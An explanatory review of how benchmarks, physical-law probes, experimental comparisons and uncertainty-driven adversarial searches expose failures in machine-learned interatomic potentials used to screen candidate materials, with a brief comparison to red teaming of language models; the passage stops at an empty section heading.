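# Automated agents that search for failures in AI models used for materials discovery

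## What the models do in a discovery pipeline and why benchmark scores miss failures

Materials discovery is the search for new solids with useful properties, such as a better battery electrode or solar absorber. Researchers now do much of this search on computers, using machine-learned models to choose which hypothetical materials deserve a computationally intensive calculation or an attempt at synthesis. The models' mistakes tend to cluster in particular chemistries or arrangements of atoms that nobody thought to test. Two studies set out to find these clusters automatically. *Proof-Carrying Materials* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) searched over chemical compositions, while *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents that can run simulations.

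Most published work of this kind tests one class of model, the machine-learned interatomic potential (MLIP). An MLIP takes the elements and positions of a set of atoms and predicts their energy, the force on each atom and often the stress on the crystal. A universal MLIP is designed to do this for most of the periodic table.

### From candidate to crystal

A discovery campaign starts with far more candidates than anyone can examine. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) estimates that laboratories have tested about 100,000 combinations of elements and that researchers have simulated about ten million. Simple chemical rules allow more than ten billion four-element materials.

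Many candidates come from substitution. A program takes a known crystal structure, such as perovskite, the structure of calcium titanate, and puts other elements on its sites. The new atoms differ in size from the old ones, so they start slightly out of place and have to be relaxed before anyone can judge the material. Relaxation moves the atoms downhill on the potential energy surface, which is their energy as a function of their positions. The slope of the surface gives the forces on the atoms. The program moves the atoms a little way along these forces, recomputes the forces, and repeats until they are close to zero.

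Those energies and forces traditionally come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that works from the density of the electrons. DFT takes minutes to hours per structure. *Energy & Force Regression on DFT Trajectories is Not Enough* (Miret, Lee and colleagues, 2025) states that the computation required grows with the third to fifth power of the number of electrons, so doubling the electrons multiplies it by 8 to 32. According to Riebesell and colleagues, DFT has taken up to 45% of the computing hours on Archer2, a British national supercomputer. An MLIP learns the potential energy surface from stored DFT results and then approximates it orders of magnitude faster, so it does the first round of relaxation and ranking.

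Ranking requires a measure of stability. Formation energy alone is not enough, because it compares a compound only with its pure elements, and a compound can be more stable than its elements and still decompose into other compounds. Suppose AB has a formation energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom, A₂B has −0.60, and AB₂ has −0.50. An equal mixture of A₂B and AB₂ has the same overall composition as AB and an energy of −0.55 eV per atom, so AB lies 0.05 eV per atom above the lowest-energy alternative. The convex hull is the lowest energy that any phase or mixture of phases reaches at each composition. A material on the hull is thermodynamically stable, and one slightly above it, called a near-hull material, may still be worth investigating.

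Candidates that the MLIP places on or near the hull go on to DFT, which relaxes them again and gives a more reliable distance from the hull. A laboratory might then try to make the candidates that pass, but passing DFT doesn't guarantee that they can be made. The usual hull describes materials at absolute zero, and the small repeating cells in these calculations can impose an order on the atoms that the real solid lacks. Riebesell and colleagues add that a relaxation can stop at a saddle point that looks like a minimum, from which the real crystal would distort into a different structure.

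A few potentials recur in the literature on failures. CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, both from 2023, were trained on MPtrj, a collection of about 1.6 million configurations from DFT relaxations of some 146,000 crystals in the Materials Project, a public database. MACE-MPA-0, from 2024, is a larger version of MACE-MP-0 trained on about 12 million configurations. Orb-v3, from 2025, was trained on about 133 million. SevenNet-Omni combines datasets from different domains and has switchable output channels, each tied to one dataset's DFT settings. Matlantis-PFP is a commercial potential from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, whose researchers also wrote *MLIP Detective*. Version 9 of Matlantis-PFP covers 96 elements and was trained on crystals, surfaces, clusters and molecules attached to surfaces (Charoenphakdee, 2026, *Introducing Matlantis-PFP v9*).

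### How selection magnifies error

Precision and recall measure how well a model filters candidates. Precision is the share of selected candidates that are truly stable, and recall is the share of truly stable candidates that the model selects. Because stable materials are rare, a model can have fairly low error rates but poor precision.

Take 100,000 candidates of which 1% are stable, and a model with a recall of 90% that wrongly passes 5% of the unstable ones. It finds 900 of the 1,000 stable materials. It also passes 5% of the other 99,000, which is 4,950. Of its 5,850 selections, 900 are right, a precision of about 15%. Writing p for the share of candidates that are stable, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

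precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

When p is small, the false-positive term swamps the rest, and raising recall from 90% to 100% barely helps.

Real models show the same effect. Matbench Discovery is the most widely used public test of stability prediction, and about 15% of the materials in its test set are stable. The table applies recall and false-positive rates from Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* to a pool in which only 1% of the materials are stable.

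| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision on the test set | Precision if 1% are stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHGNet | 75.8% | 13.2% | 51% | 5% |
| MACE-MP-0 | 79.6% | 10.7% | 58% | 7% |
| MACE-MPA-0 | 85.1% | 2.7% | 85% | 24% |
| Orb-v3 | 90.7% | 1.8% | 90% | 34% |

The last column assumes that the error rates carry over to the new pool, which may not be true. If most of the added unstable candidates lie far above the hull, a model will reject them easily and do better than in the table. If most lie close to the hull, it will do worse. Still, p should get smaller over time, because Riebesell and colleagues expect the share of undiscovered stable structures to fall as databases fill up.

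Errors matter most near the hull. MACE-MPA-0 has a mean error of 0.028 eV per atom on the test set, which is small for the field but larger than many candidates' distance from the hull. Riebesell and colleagues call the zone where the average error exceeds that distance the "triangle of peril". They also found that the models they tested were more likely to misclassify a material 0.2 eV per atom above the hull as stable than one 0.2 eV per atom below it as unstable. They suggest this is because the training data contain unusually many stable materials, which teaches a model to predict low energies too often.

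Selection then adds another bias. Suppose two candidates both lie 0.04 eV per atom above the hull, and the model predicts one 0.05 eV per atom too low and the other 0.05 too high. The first passes as stable and the second is rejected. The selected materials therefore tend to look more stable than they are, even if the model's errors average to zero over the whole pool. The more candidates a campaign screens, the more chances there are for the model to underestimate a material's energy.

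Budget limits reduce this problem. Few campaigns check everything a model passes. They rank the candidates and send the top few thousand to DFT, and precision is usually higher among those top candidates. On Matbench Discovery, the 10,000 materials that one strong model (EquiformerV2 + DeNS) ranked as most stable included 6.33 times as many stable ones as a random draw would, against a ceiling of about 6.5. But that result comes from a pool where one material in seven is stable, and it is weak evidence about models with systematic errors. If a model predicted energies that were too low for a whole family of materials, they would all rise to the top of the list together.

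False positives are also easier to notice than false negatives. A false positive wastes a DFT run or weeks of laboratory work, and Riebesell and colleagues regard it as typically the more expensive error. A false negative goes unnoticed because nobody runs DFT on a rejected candidate.

### What the two main benchmarks measure

Matbench Discovery simulates the first half of the pipeline. A model receives about 215,000 unrelaxed structures made by substitution and predicts the energy of each after relaxation. The benchmark compares that energy with a fixed hull built from DFT data and classifies the material as stable or unstable. Because the hull is fixed, any error in the predicted energy becomes an equal error in the hull distance, and a model's systematic errors cannot cancel out. The benchmark's strengths are that its test set is larger than the basic set of training crystals and that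 it scores models on correct decisions rather than small average errors.

In late November 2026, Matbench Discovery ranked 49 models by a combined score. The F1 score for stability, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, makes up 50% of it, errors in heat conduction 40%, and errors in relaxed geometry 10%. DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT led with a combined score of 0.913 and a precision of 93%. SevenNet-Omni (i12 version) ranked 16th, Orb-v3 19th, MACE-MPA-0 25th, MACE-MP-0 41st and CHGNet 48th.

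Scores at the top of the leaderboard are close, and the rankings change quickly. EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) announced in February that its model PET-OAM-XL had taken first place. By late November the model was eighth, 0.015 behind the leader. In the 2026 talk *Beyond the Benchmark*, Jain, one of the creators of Matbench Discovery, says standard benchmarks are beginning to saturate and asks how much higher scores will help with actual materials design.

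In *MLIP Arena*, Chiang, Kreiman and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks tied to one set of DFT results reward overfitting and become outdated as training sets grow, and that test data may leak into training. Their platform mostly tests whether a model's behavior is physically realistic. The five tasks on its public board are the energy curves of pairs of identical atoms, two tests that squeeze and stretch crystals, simulations under heating and compression, and a simulation of burning hydrogen.

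MACE-MPA-0 led the board, which lists it as MACE-MPA, on 1 March 2026. Charoenphakdee reported in August that version 9 of Matlantis-PFP ties with it and ranks first on three of the five tasks. The developer was testing its own product, and the tie is slightly uncertain because the combustion simulation gives different results from run to run. Preferred Networks notes that the most favourable of its five runs would have changed the overall ranking.

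The two benchmarks rank models differently. MACE-MPA-0 shares first place on one and is 25th on the other, although they do not cover the same set of models. Rankings also differ within Matbench Discovery, which now reports a test on pairs of atoms but leaves it out of the combined score. The leader scores 0.141 on that test, where higher is better, while M3GNet, a 2022 model in 47th place, scores 0.744. Chiang and colleagues had seen the same pattern among earlier models. They suggested that it arises because errors in the many interactions between atoms can cancel in a bulk crystal, so the total energy is right while the individual parts are wrong. Anything that breaks up the crystal environment could expose these errors.

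### What a fixed test set leaves out

The simplest limit of a benchmark is its size. Chemical rules allow about 47,000 four-element materials for every one of the 215,000 structures in Matbench Discovery. The atoms in each material can also be arranged in infinitely many ways, and a high-temperature simulation passes through many of these arrangements.

Training sets and benchmarks also cover materials unevenly. Miret and colleagues point out that they mostly contain single ideal crystals at zero temperature and pressure. Devices contain defects and interfaces between materials, and they run warm. Metallic glasses, polymers and doped semiconductors are scarce in or missing from the common datasets. Success on ordinary crystals may not transfer even to fairly similar materials. When Chiang and colleagues tested whether models could predict which two-dimensional materials would hold their shape,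 the best F1 score was 0.42.

A benchmark can also include the right material but test too few of its properties. One standard test of molecules on metal surfaces scores the energy of a molecule at its resting position. For carbon monoxide on copper, MACE-MPA-0 matches the experimental value to within 0.04 eV, but Okuno and colleagues found that it predicts a false energy barrier to the molecule leaving the surface. That barrier would matter to anyone simulating a catalyst, and the benchmark could not detect it.

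Adding more test cases helps, but every new case with a DFT reference requires another DFT calculation, and the cases still reflect what their designers thought of. This is the argument for an adaptive search, which uses the results so far to decide where to test next. Benchmarks are still useful for comparing models fairly, which an adaptive search does not allow because it tests each model on different cases.

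Other models in the pipeline have had less of this kind of testing. The American standards institute NIST runs the JARVIS-Leaderboard, which covers models that predict a property directly and has over a thousand contributed results on fixed datasets. LeMaterial's *LeMat-GenBench* covers models that generate crystals. Neither benchmark is a search for failures. *LeMat-GenBench* also depends on potentials of the kind discussed here, because it judges the stability of generated crystals with an ensemble of MACE-MP, Orb-v3 and a third potential called UMA. LeMaterial recomputed the benchmark's energy scores in November 2026 after correcting that ensemble. An error shared by all three potentials would affect the generators' scores, and a generator tuned to score well could learn to produce crystals that the potentials wrongly rate as stable.

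### What carries over from red teaming

Searching for failures in these models is closely related to red teaming in language model testing, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before they do harm. In automated red teaming, one program writes prompts for a language model, checks whether the replies are harmful or wrong, and uses the results to write better prompts. Okuno and colleagues place their method alongside this work and borrow both its adaptive approach and its aim of finding patterns of failure rather than isolated errors.

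Unlike a chatbot, a materials model usually has no malicious users. Its failures arise in ordinary work, and the discovery pipeline itself uncovers them. The pipeline searches huge pools of candidates for the lowest predicted energies, so it collects the materials whose energies the model most underestimates. This changes which findings matter. One reliable attack on a chatbot is a problem even if no ordinary user would ever stumble on it, because attackers share what works. A crystal that a potential gets wrong matters only if some campaign or simulation is likely to reach it or similar structures, or if the error points to a wider fault.

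The inputs also differ, because any string of characters is a possible prompt but most random arrangements of atoms are meaningless. Many potentials give a nonsensical energy when two nuclei are almost on top of each other, but finding such a failure reveals very little. The search has to use arrangements that a real material or a realistic simulation could reach. That boundary is not always clear, since simulations at extreme temperature and pressure do push atoms very close together.

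Checking an answer also takes far longer than it does for a chatbot, whose reply a person or a second model can judge in seconds. The reference check on a potential, known as the oracle, is usually a DFT calculation, and a single question may need dozens of them. To check the carbon monoxide barrier, Okuno and colleagues ran DFT on 25 arrangements along the path that MACE-MPA-0 predicted and on 25 more for a comparison model. The oracle can also be wrong. Miret and colleagues cite errors of around 0.5 eV when a common form of DFT predicts how strongly molecules bind to metal surfaces.

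Searches therefore start with evidence that takes little compute, such as disagreement between separately trained potentials or a prediction that breaks a physical law, and save DFT for the most suspicious cases. Developers of potentials have long used similar signals in active learning, where they use a model's uncertainty to choose the next structures to calculate and add to the training set. A failure search looks for the model's errors without changing the model.

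## What counts as a failure

The literature contains at least five definitions of failure. Each requires different evidence, and a potential can pass under one definition and fail under another.

| Test | Evidence needed | What a failure establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Error against DFT | A DFT calculation on the same atoms | The model is a poor copy of DFT for those atoms |
| Broken physical law | The model's own predictions | The predictions cannot all be right |
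| Disagreement between models | Predictions from other potentials | At least one of the models is wrong |
| Wrong screening decision | DFT energies and a convex hull | The pipeline would keep or discard the wrong material |
| Disagreement with experiment | A measurement | The model, DFT, the simulation or the measurement is wrong |

### Errors against DFT and wrong screening decisions

The most direct test is to run DFT on the same arrangement of atoms and compare the energies. How large a difference counts as a failure depends on the use. Suppose a screen accepts only materials on or below the hull of known materials. DFT places one material 0.30 eV per atom above the hull, and a potential places it 0.10 above. The error of 0.20 is about seven times MACE-MPA-0's average on Matbench Discovery, but the screen would reject the material with either value. An error of 0.01 can matter more. If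 a material lies 0.005 eV per atom below the hull and the potential places it 0.005 above, the screen rejects a stable material.

A low average error is also weak evidence that a model will correctly predict the quantities researchers go on to calculate. In *MS25*, Maxson, Soyemi and colleagues trained five kinds of potential on systems that included liquid water, an oxide surface, porous crystals called zeolites and a five-metal alloy. They checked lattice constants, volumes and reaction barriers as well as energies and forces. Low errors in energy and force did not guarantee correct values for the other properties, and potentials trained on one zeolite framework were unreliable on others.

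The number of wrong decisions depends heavily on the screen's setup. *Proof-Carrying Materials* reports a recall of 0.07 for a stability screen of 25,000 materials that used a single potential. One of its examples is TlBiSe₂, a well-studied material that conducts electricity only on its surface, which is stable according to DFT but rejected by CHGNet. However, Matbench Discovery reports a recall of 0.758 for CHGNet on materials from the same collection. A gap this large is probably due more to the procedure than to the potential, so a figure like 0.07 means little without details of the structures, hull and cut-off used.

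### Disagreement between models

A committee test compares separately trained potentials but cannot show which one is wrong. Okuno and colleagues tell their agents to treat disagreement only as grounds for suspicion and to use physical reasoning to decide which model is most likely to be wrong. If a committee member behaves worse than the target, the agents record it for a later investigation.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that a prediction is right. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) links these models' failures to chemical environments that are scarce in their training data. Many potentials share training data, so they can make the same mistakes where that data is sparse. Okuno and colleagues' agents follow a rule that a test is suspect if every model shows the same anomaly. This protects against badly designed tests, but it could also lead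 an agent to dismiss a real error that all the models share.

Disagreement between potentials cannot single out the worst cases when they disagree about nearly everything. *Proof-Carrying Materials* compared the forces that CHGNet, MACE and a third potential, TensorNet, predicted for 5,000 artificial structures. No pair of potentials had a correlation above 0.13.

### Laws that the true energy surface obeys

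A broken physical law is stronger evidence because it needs no independent check. Okuno and colleagues treat one as decisive if the law applies exactly to the quantity in question. Many suspicious results involve quantities that no exact law covers. For example, no law forbids an energy barrier between a molecule and a metal surface, so they needed DFT to check the one for carbon monoxide on copper.

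In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) built a graded test from laws that apply exactly. They collected properties that the true potential energy surface must have for any material, sorted them into four families and wrote fourteen short tests, called probes.

| Family | Probes | Examples of what must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry and invariance | 5 | Rotating the atoms leaves the energy unchanged, and a crystal's energy per atom does not depend on which repeating cell describes it |
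| Self-consistency | 5 | Energy, forces and stress all follow from a single surface |
| Thermal equilibrium | 3 | In a simulation at fixed temperature, different ways of calculating the temperature agree |
| Regularity | 1 | Stretching a bond traces a smooth energy curve with one minimum |

Every probe measures a deviation d from the exact value and converts it to a score:

S = exp(−d/λ)

Hänseroth and Dreßler fixed the scale λ for each probe. A potential with no deviation scores 1, and one whose deviation equals λ scores about 0.37.

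**Force–energy consistency.** The force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy, F = −dE/ds, where s is the distance the atom has moved. The probe moves one of two neighboring atoms up to 0.15 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a meter) each way along the bond, and records the energy and predicted force at 31 points. It then calculates the downhill slope from the energies alone, and d is the average mismatch between that slope and the predicted force.

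Many potentials calculate forces by differentiating their energy, so the forces automatically match the energy. Others predict forces as a separate output, which is faster but doesn't guarantee a match. When the two don't match, atoms can move around a closed loop and return to their starting positions with more energy than they started with, so the total energy drifts in a long simulation.

Hänseroth and Dreßler checked the probe on the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula for the attraction and repulsion between two atoms, for which they knew every correct answer. They made an altered version that kept the exact energies but had forces belonging to a slightly different energy curve. Its average force error was only 0.015 eV/Å. The probe found d = 0.042 eV/Å, and λ is 0.05, so:

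S = exp(−0.042/0.05) = exp(−0.84) ≈ 0.43

A second version had the same wrong forces, plus wrong energies that matched them. It scored 1.00. Its energy error is larger than the first version's, but its forces and energies describe a single surface.

**Symmetry.** The rotation probe applies eight random rotations to a cluster of 13 atoms. The energy should stay the same, and the forces should rotate with the atoms. An energy change of 0.001 eV for the whole cluster is enough to lower the score to 0.37, even if the forces are perfect. Some potentials have rotational symmetry built in, while others must learn it from examples. A separate probe tests mirror symmetry with a crystal in which one shear stress must be zero. A potential that predicts a nonzero stress there would slowly skew the crystal in any simulation that lets its shape change.

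**Equipartition.** Atoms near an energy minimum vibrate in a set of independent patterns called normal modes. At a given temperature, each mode stores the same average energy, so stiff modes move a little and soft ones move a lot. In symbols, every mode should satisfy

ω²⟨Q²⟩ / (k_B T) = 1

where ω is the mode's angular frequency, ⟨Q²⟩ is its mean squared displacement weighted by mass, T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The probe gets ω from the curvature of the surface and ⟨Q²⟩ from a short simulation at 30 kelvin. It then compares the median ratio with 1. When Hänseroth and Dreßler added a swirling force that no energy surface could produce, the median ratio rose to 161. Short simulations are noisy, however. The unaltered Lennard-Jones potential scored only 0.90 in the main comparison, so this probe can catch gross faults but cannot rank good potentials.

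### Defects that energy and force errors miss

Hänseroth and Dreßler built a separate defective version of the Lennard-Jones potential to test each probe, and every probe detected its intended defect. In three of the fourteen cases, the defective potential had exactly zero error in both energy and force.

Those three cases come from only two defects, both of which affect the stress. One added the forbidden shear and scored 0.00 on the mirror probe. The other multiplied every stress by 1.5, and scored 0.00 on the probe that compares stress with energy and 0.25 on the one that compares stress with forces. A test set that included stresses could have caught both defects, so these cases support testing more outputs as well as testing physical laws. The practical harm from the scaling defect would depend on how the model was used. A crystal relaxed at zero pressure would still reach the right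 shape, because 1.5 times zero is zero, but elastic constants calculated from the stress would be 50% too high.

An average error can also hide a defect in the energy itself. One altered potential had a narrow dip in its energy curve, which created a false minimum where atoms could settle as the bond broke. Its average energy error was eighteen times smaller than that of a broad, harmless alteration. On the smoothness probe, the dip scored 0.05 and the harmless alteration scored 0.98.

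### Results for 64 potentials

Hänseroth and Dreßler then ran the probes on 64 published potentials, using small structures made from each of ten elements. The median run took 24 minutes on one workstation. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, so that one very bad result pulls down the overall score. Overall scores for the published potentials ranged from 0.95 for MACE-MPA-0 to 0.01 for ORB-v2. The unaltered Lennard-Jones potential scored 0.99.

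The order is only weakly related to how well the models screen materials. This table compares some of the scores with the Matbench Discovery ranks from late November 2026.

| Model | Rank on Matbench Discovery (of 49) | Score on the physical-law probes |
|---|---|---|
| PET-OAM-XL | 8 | 0.11 |
| SevenNet-Omni (i12) | 16 | 0.87 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | 25 | 0.95 |
| MACE-MP-0 (three sizes) | 41 | 0.92–0.95 |
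| CHGNet | 48 | 0.64 |

PET-OAM-XL shows how much the scoring rules matter. It scores above 0.9 on eight of the fourteen probes but close to zero on the rotation probe, and its design doesn't guarantee consistent predictions when a structure is rotated. An ordinary average would give it 0.75. On the rotation probe, a deviation of about 0.028 (the energy error in eV plus the force error in eV/Å) is enough for the lowest possible score. A potential with that score would get 0.14 overall even if it were perfect on the other thirteen probes. If the whole deviation were in the energy, it would be about 0.002 eV per atom, which is smaller than the usual error against DFT. PET-OAM-XL's real deviation may be larger, but a low total does not by itself show that a potential is unfit for screening.

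The individual probes are more informative. Two versions of Orb-v3 share most of their network, but the one that predicts forces directly scored 0.21 on force–energy consistency, while the one that derives them from the energy scored 0.82. Hänseroth and Dreßler don't argue for abandoning direct forces, since the extra speed can be worth the lower consistency.

Another probe relaxes a cluster and checks whether sliding or turning the whole cluster meets no resistance. The Lennard-Jones potential scored 0.999, while the best of the 64 models scored 0.86 and the median was 0.61, so vibrations calculated with these models may be unreliable.

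Numerical precision complicates the comparison. The 14 models that can calculate in double precision had a median total of 0.91, against 0.71 for the 50 that use single precision. Rounding accounts for some of the difference, but the 14 also come from only two families of models, so the data cannot separate the effect of precision from that of model design.

### What a high score leaves untested

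The Lennard-Jones potential scores 0.99 but describes almost no real material well. The probes test whether a potential energy surface is consistent with itself, and a consistent surface can still have the wrong energies, so Hänseroth and Dreßler call a high score necessary but not sufficient.

MACE-MPA-0, for example, has the highest score of the 64 potentials, but Okuno and colleagues found that it is badly wrong for oxygen on nickel. It places an oxygen atom at a normal bonding distance from the surface, yet gives the bonded system an energy 3.09 eV higher than that of the separated surface and atom. The ten elements in the probes include neither oxygen nor any transition metal. Adding them might not have revealed the failure, because Okuno and colleagues' agents found no sign that the forces were inconsistent with the energy.

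The probes are still useful alongside reference errors. They exposed a fine-tuned potential whose force errors had improved while the rest of its energy surface had worsened.

### Comparison with experiment

Neither DFT comparisons nor physical laws check a model against measurements of real materials. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) compared six potentials with laboratory measurements on about 1,500 minerals. It simulated the minerals for 50 trillionths of a second, some at extreme temperatures and pressures. A simulation failed if it broke down early or finished with a property more than 100% off the measured value.

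CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85% of the minerals, while Orb and MatterSim completed every simulation. Energy and force errors near the start of a simulation were a poor guide to whether it would break down. The four most stable potentials predicted densities to within roughly 10% on average, but Mannan and colleagues put the acceptable error at 2–3%.

Orb passed the stability test but failed on stiffness. Its elastic constants for a separate set of 100 minerals were off by more than 80% on average. Elastic constants depend on the curvature of the energy surface, and Mannan and colleagues suspect that Orb gets the curvature wrong because it predicts forces directly. That cannot be the full explanation, because UMA derives its forces from an energy and was trained on about 500 million structures, yet its error in Young's modulus, a standard measure of stiffness, was 79%.

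A disagreement with experiment is the hardest failure to trace, because the potential may be reproducing an error in DFT. Most training data come from a version of DFT called PBE, which tends to predict chemical bonds that are too weak and crystals that are too large. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues had to correct their computed crystal dimensions for this reason in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023). If PBE makes a crystal 1% too long in each direction, its density comes out about 3% too low. A potential that reproduced PBE perfectly could therefore miss the 2–3% target.

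### When the DFT reference is wrong

DFT would be exact if anyone knew the exact functional, the formula that gives the electrons' energy from their density. Researchers instead choose among approximations, such as PBE, and each does better on some materials than on others. Miret and colleagues add that two DFT programs can give different energies and forces with the same functional because they handle numerical details differently. A potential trained on data from one program learns to reproduce the effects of that program's numerical methods.

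Even a single database can contain energies calculated in different ways. The Materials Project applies a correction called Hubbard U to certain transition metals when they occur with oxygen or fluorine. Okuno and colleagues traced the oxygen-on-nickel error to training data that combined corrected and uncorrected energies, which were all valid DFT results but together did not describe a single energy surface.

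One safeguard is to repeat the check with a second functional. *Proof-Carrying Materials* compared 814 materials with a database that uses a functional other than PBE and confirmed 682 of CHGNet's apparent failures. Those failures are therefore less likely to be specific to PBE, though they could still reflect errors that both functionals share.

Some systems are hard for every common functional, including materials whose electrons interact so strongly that an approximation based on average density breaks down. The chromium dimer, a molecule of two chromium atoms, is a notorious case. Okuno and colleagues left it out of a comparison because the potentials disagreed about it even near its normal bond length, so there was no baseline to judge against. A PBE calculation on two atoms takes little computing, but it would not have settled which potential was right.

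Some methods, such as coupled cluster theory, are more accurate than DFT. But in the form chemists treat as their standard, coupled cluster theory requires computation that grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so doubling the electrons multiplies the work by 128. Until recently this confined the method to small molecules, and DFT remains the practical reference for most crystals. If a potential trained on PBE differs greatly from PBE, that shows it has failed to learn its training method, but it shows an error about the real material only where PBE is accurate.

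### Predicted stability and real materials

Two projects from November 2023 led to public disputes over whether materials that DFT rates as stable are real, new and useful.

Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed about 380,000 of them as stable. In a 2024 commentary, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri argued that there was little evidence of compounds in the list that were at once new, credible and useful. Miret and colleagues cite the commentary in warning that discoveries by machine learning may have limited experimental use. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed out that outside laboratories had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials (736 by the published count). Both sides can be right, because a crystal can be stable in DFT calculations, and even exist, without being of much use to a chemist.

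The second dispute was about experimental evidence. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, attempted 58 predicted compounds in 17 days, and Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41. A group of chemists and crystallographers replied in 2024 that the work had found no new materials. They argued that the automatic analysis of X-ray diffraction patterns was unreliable and that many of the products were probably known compounds. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real solids different elements often share positions at random.

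In their *Author Correction* of January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged the concerns about both identification and novelty. They said a manual re-analysis upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive, and they lowered the count to 36 successes out of 57 targets. They now use "new" to mean new to the system that made the predictions, not necessarily new to science.

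None of this shows that an interatomic potential made an error. A potential could match DFT exactly for an ordered crystal, and DFT could be accurate for that crystal, while the laboratory made a disordered one. Using synthesis to test a model therefore requires checking whether the laboratory made the structure that the model evaluated.

### How much a failure matters

The importance of a confirmed failure depends on whether researchers would encounter it in realistic work, how large the error is, and how many materials it affects.

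The same error can have very different effects in different uses. For example, MACE-MPA-0 predicts a false energy barrier of about 0.2 eV for carbon monoxide on copper. In the simplest theory of reaction rates, a barrier of height B slows a process by a factor of exp(B/k_B T). A 0.2 eV barrier would therefore slow it by a factor of about 2,300 at 300 kelvin, but only about 48 at 600 kelvin.

Failure rates can exaggerate how widespread a problem is. *Proof-Carrying Materials* counts any predicted force above 50 eV/Å as a failure, and by that measure CHGNet fails on 31% of compositions and MACE on 73%. But the atoms were in artificial positions that no campaign would use, so these rates don't estimate how often the potentials fail in practice. A better measure would be the number of affected candidates in a real screening pool, or the share of a realistic simulation that passes through the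 faulty region.

In Okuno and colleagues' method, agents rank possible failures by how wrong the model would be and how much the affected region matters in applications. At least one test must then measure the fault under realistic conditions, and if the effect disappears there, the agent has reason to drop the finding. In one case, SevenNet-Omni predicted too much attraction between certain pairs of widely separated atoms. The effect was negligible when the same pairs were inside a solid, so the problem was limited to thin gases.

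A small error across a large family of materials can harm a screening campaign more than a large error on a few. If a potential is wrong by 2 eV per atom for 10 of 100,000 candidates, those errors can cause at most 10 wrong decisions. Suppose it also predicts energies 0.03 eV per atom too low for a family of 20,000 oxides, a tenth of which lie less than 0.03 eV per atom above the hull. It would then pass about 2,000 unstable materials as stable. The 2 eV error would matter more, though, to someone planning to simulate one of the 10 materials it affects.

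## Algorithms that search structures and compositions for errors

Algorithms that search for a potential's errors are older than language-model agents. Most keep the material fixed and move its atoms toward arrangements where the potential is likely to be wrong. Researchers developed these methods mainly for active learning, but they can also be used solely to find failures. *Proof-Carrying Materials* instead varies the composition, looking for families of materials that a potential gets wrong.

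### Moving atoms toward uncertainty

Researchers usually find atomic arrangements that a potential predicts poorly by running a simulation with it until one appears. This is slow because the simulation spends most of its time in low-energy arrangements that the potential already predicts well. *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks* (Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli, 2021) adapts a faster method from image recognition, where researchers calculate which small changes to a picture are most likely to make a classifier mislabel it.

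A direct version would move the atoms wherever the model's error grows fastest, but measuring the error takes a DFT calculation at every step. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues used disagreement within a committee instead. They trained five neural networks of the same design on different portions of the data. For an arrangement X of n atoms, the committee's disagreement about the forces is

σ_F²(X) = 1/(M − 1) · Σ_m [ 1/(3n) · Σ (F⁽ᵐ⁾ − F̄)² ]

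where M is the number of networks, F⁽ᵐ⁾ is a force component predicted by network m, F̄ is the committee's average for that component, and the inner sum runs over all 3n components.

An attack that only maximized this quantity would soon push atoms into each other, where the networks disagree wildly and no real material ever goes. The attack therefore looks for a displacement δ that maximizes

exp(−Ē(X + δ) / k_B T) · σ_F²(X + δ)

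where Ē is the average predicted energy. The exponential is the Boltzmann factor, which measures how likely a system at temperature T is to visit a state of that energy.

The temperature sets how much extra energy the attack allows in exchange for more disagreement. An arrangement with ten times the variance scores better if its extra energy is below 2.3 k_B T, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. At room temperature, that allowance is only 0.06 eV. For the ammonia molecule, Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues set k_B T to 20 kilocalories per mole (0.87 eV), equivalent to a temperature of about 10,000 kelvin, which raised the allowance to 2 eV. They deliberately made "thermally reachable" a loose limit so that uncertainty would drive the search.

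The full procedure is:

1. Train the committee on different random splits of the existing reference data.
2. Take a known structure and nudge its atoms slightly, by about 0.01 Å for ammonia.
3. Predict the energy and forces with every network and compute the objective.
4. Differentiate the objective with respect to the atomic positions and move the atoms a short way uphill.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. The ammonia attacks ran for 60 rounds.
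6. Where needed, remove near-duplicates and any structure whose disagreement is no higher than usual for the training data.
7. Run the reference calculation on the remaining structures and compare it with the predictions.

Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues then added the new results to the training data and started again. Someone who only wanted to test the potential could stop at step 7.

An experiment repeated more than 100 times compared the attack with random displacement on an artificial energy surface with two valleys, starting from data in only one of them. The points found by random displacement had a median energy about ten times higher than those found by the attack, and networks retrained on the random points ended with two to three times the error. The ammonia results were similar. Random displacements of up to 0.3 Å produced varied shapes, but many had energies that no ordinary simulation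 would reach. This problem gets worse in larger systems, because moving more atoms at random makes it more likely that two of them will collide.

The choice of which motions to search also matters, because a search can only find failures along the motions its designer allows. For example, alanine dipeptide is a small, flexible molecule whose important motions are rotations about two of its bonds. Moving atoms individually may not produce a coordinated rotation, so Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues searched over the two rotation angles directly.

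The Boltzmann factor also has a weakness, because it uses the energy predicted by the committee. If the networks wrongly assign a low energy to an impossible arrangement, the attack treats that arrangement as reachable. The reference calculation at the end will expose the mistake, but running it uses some of the computing budget.

### Aiming for an error of known size

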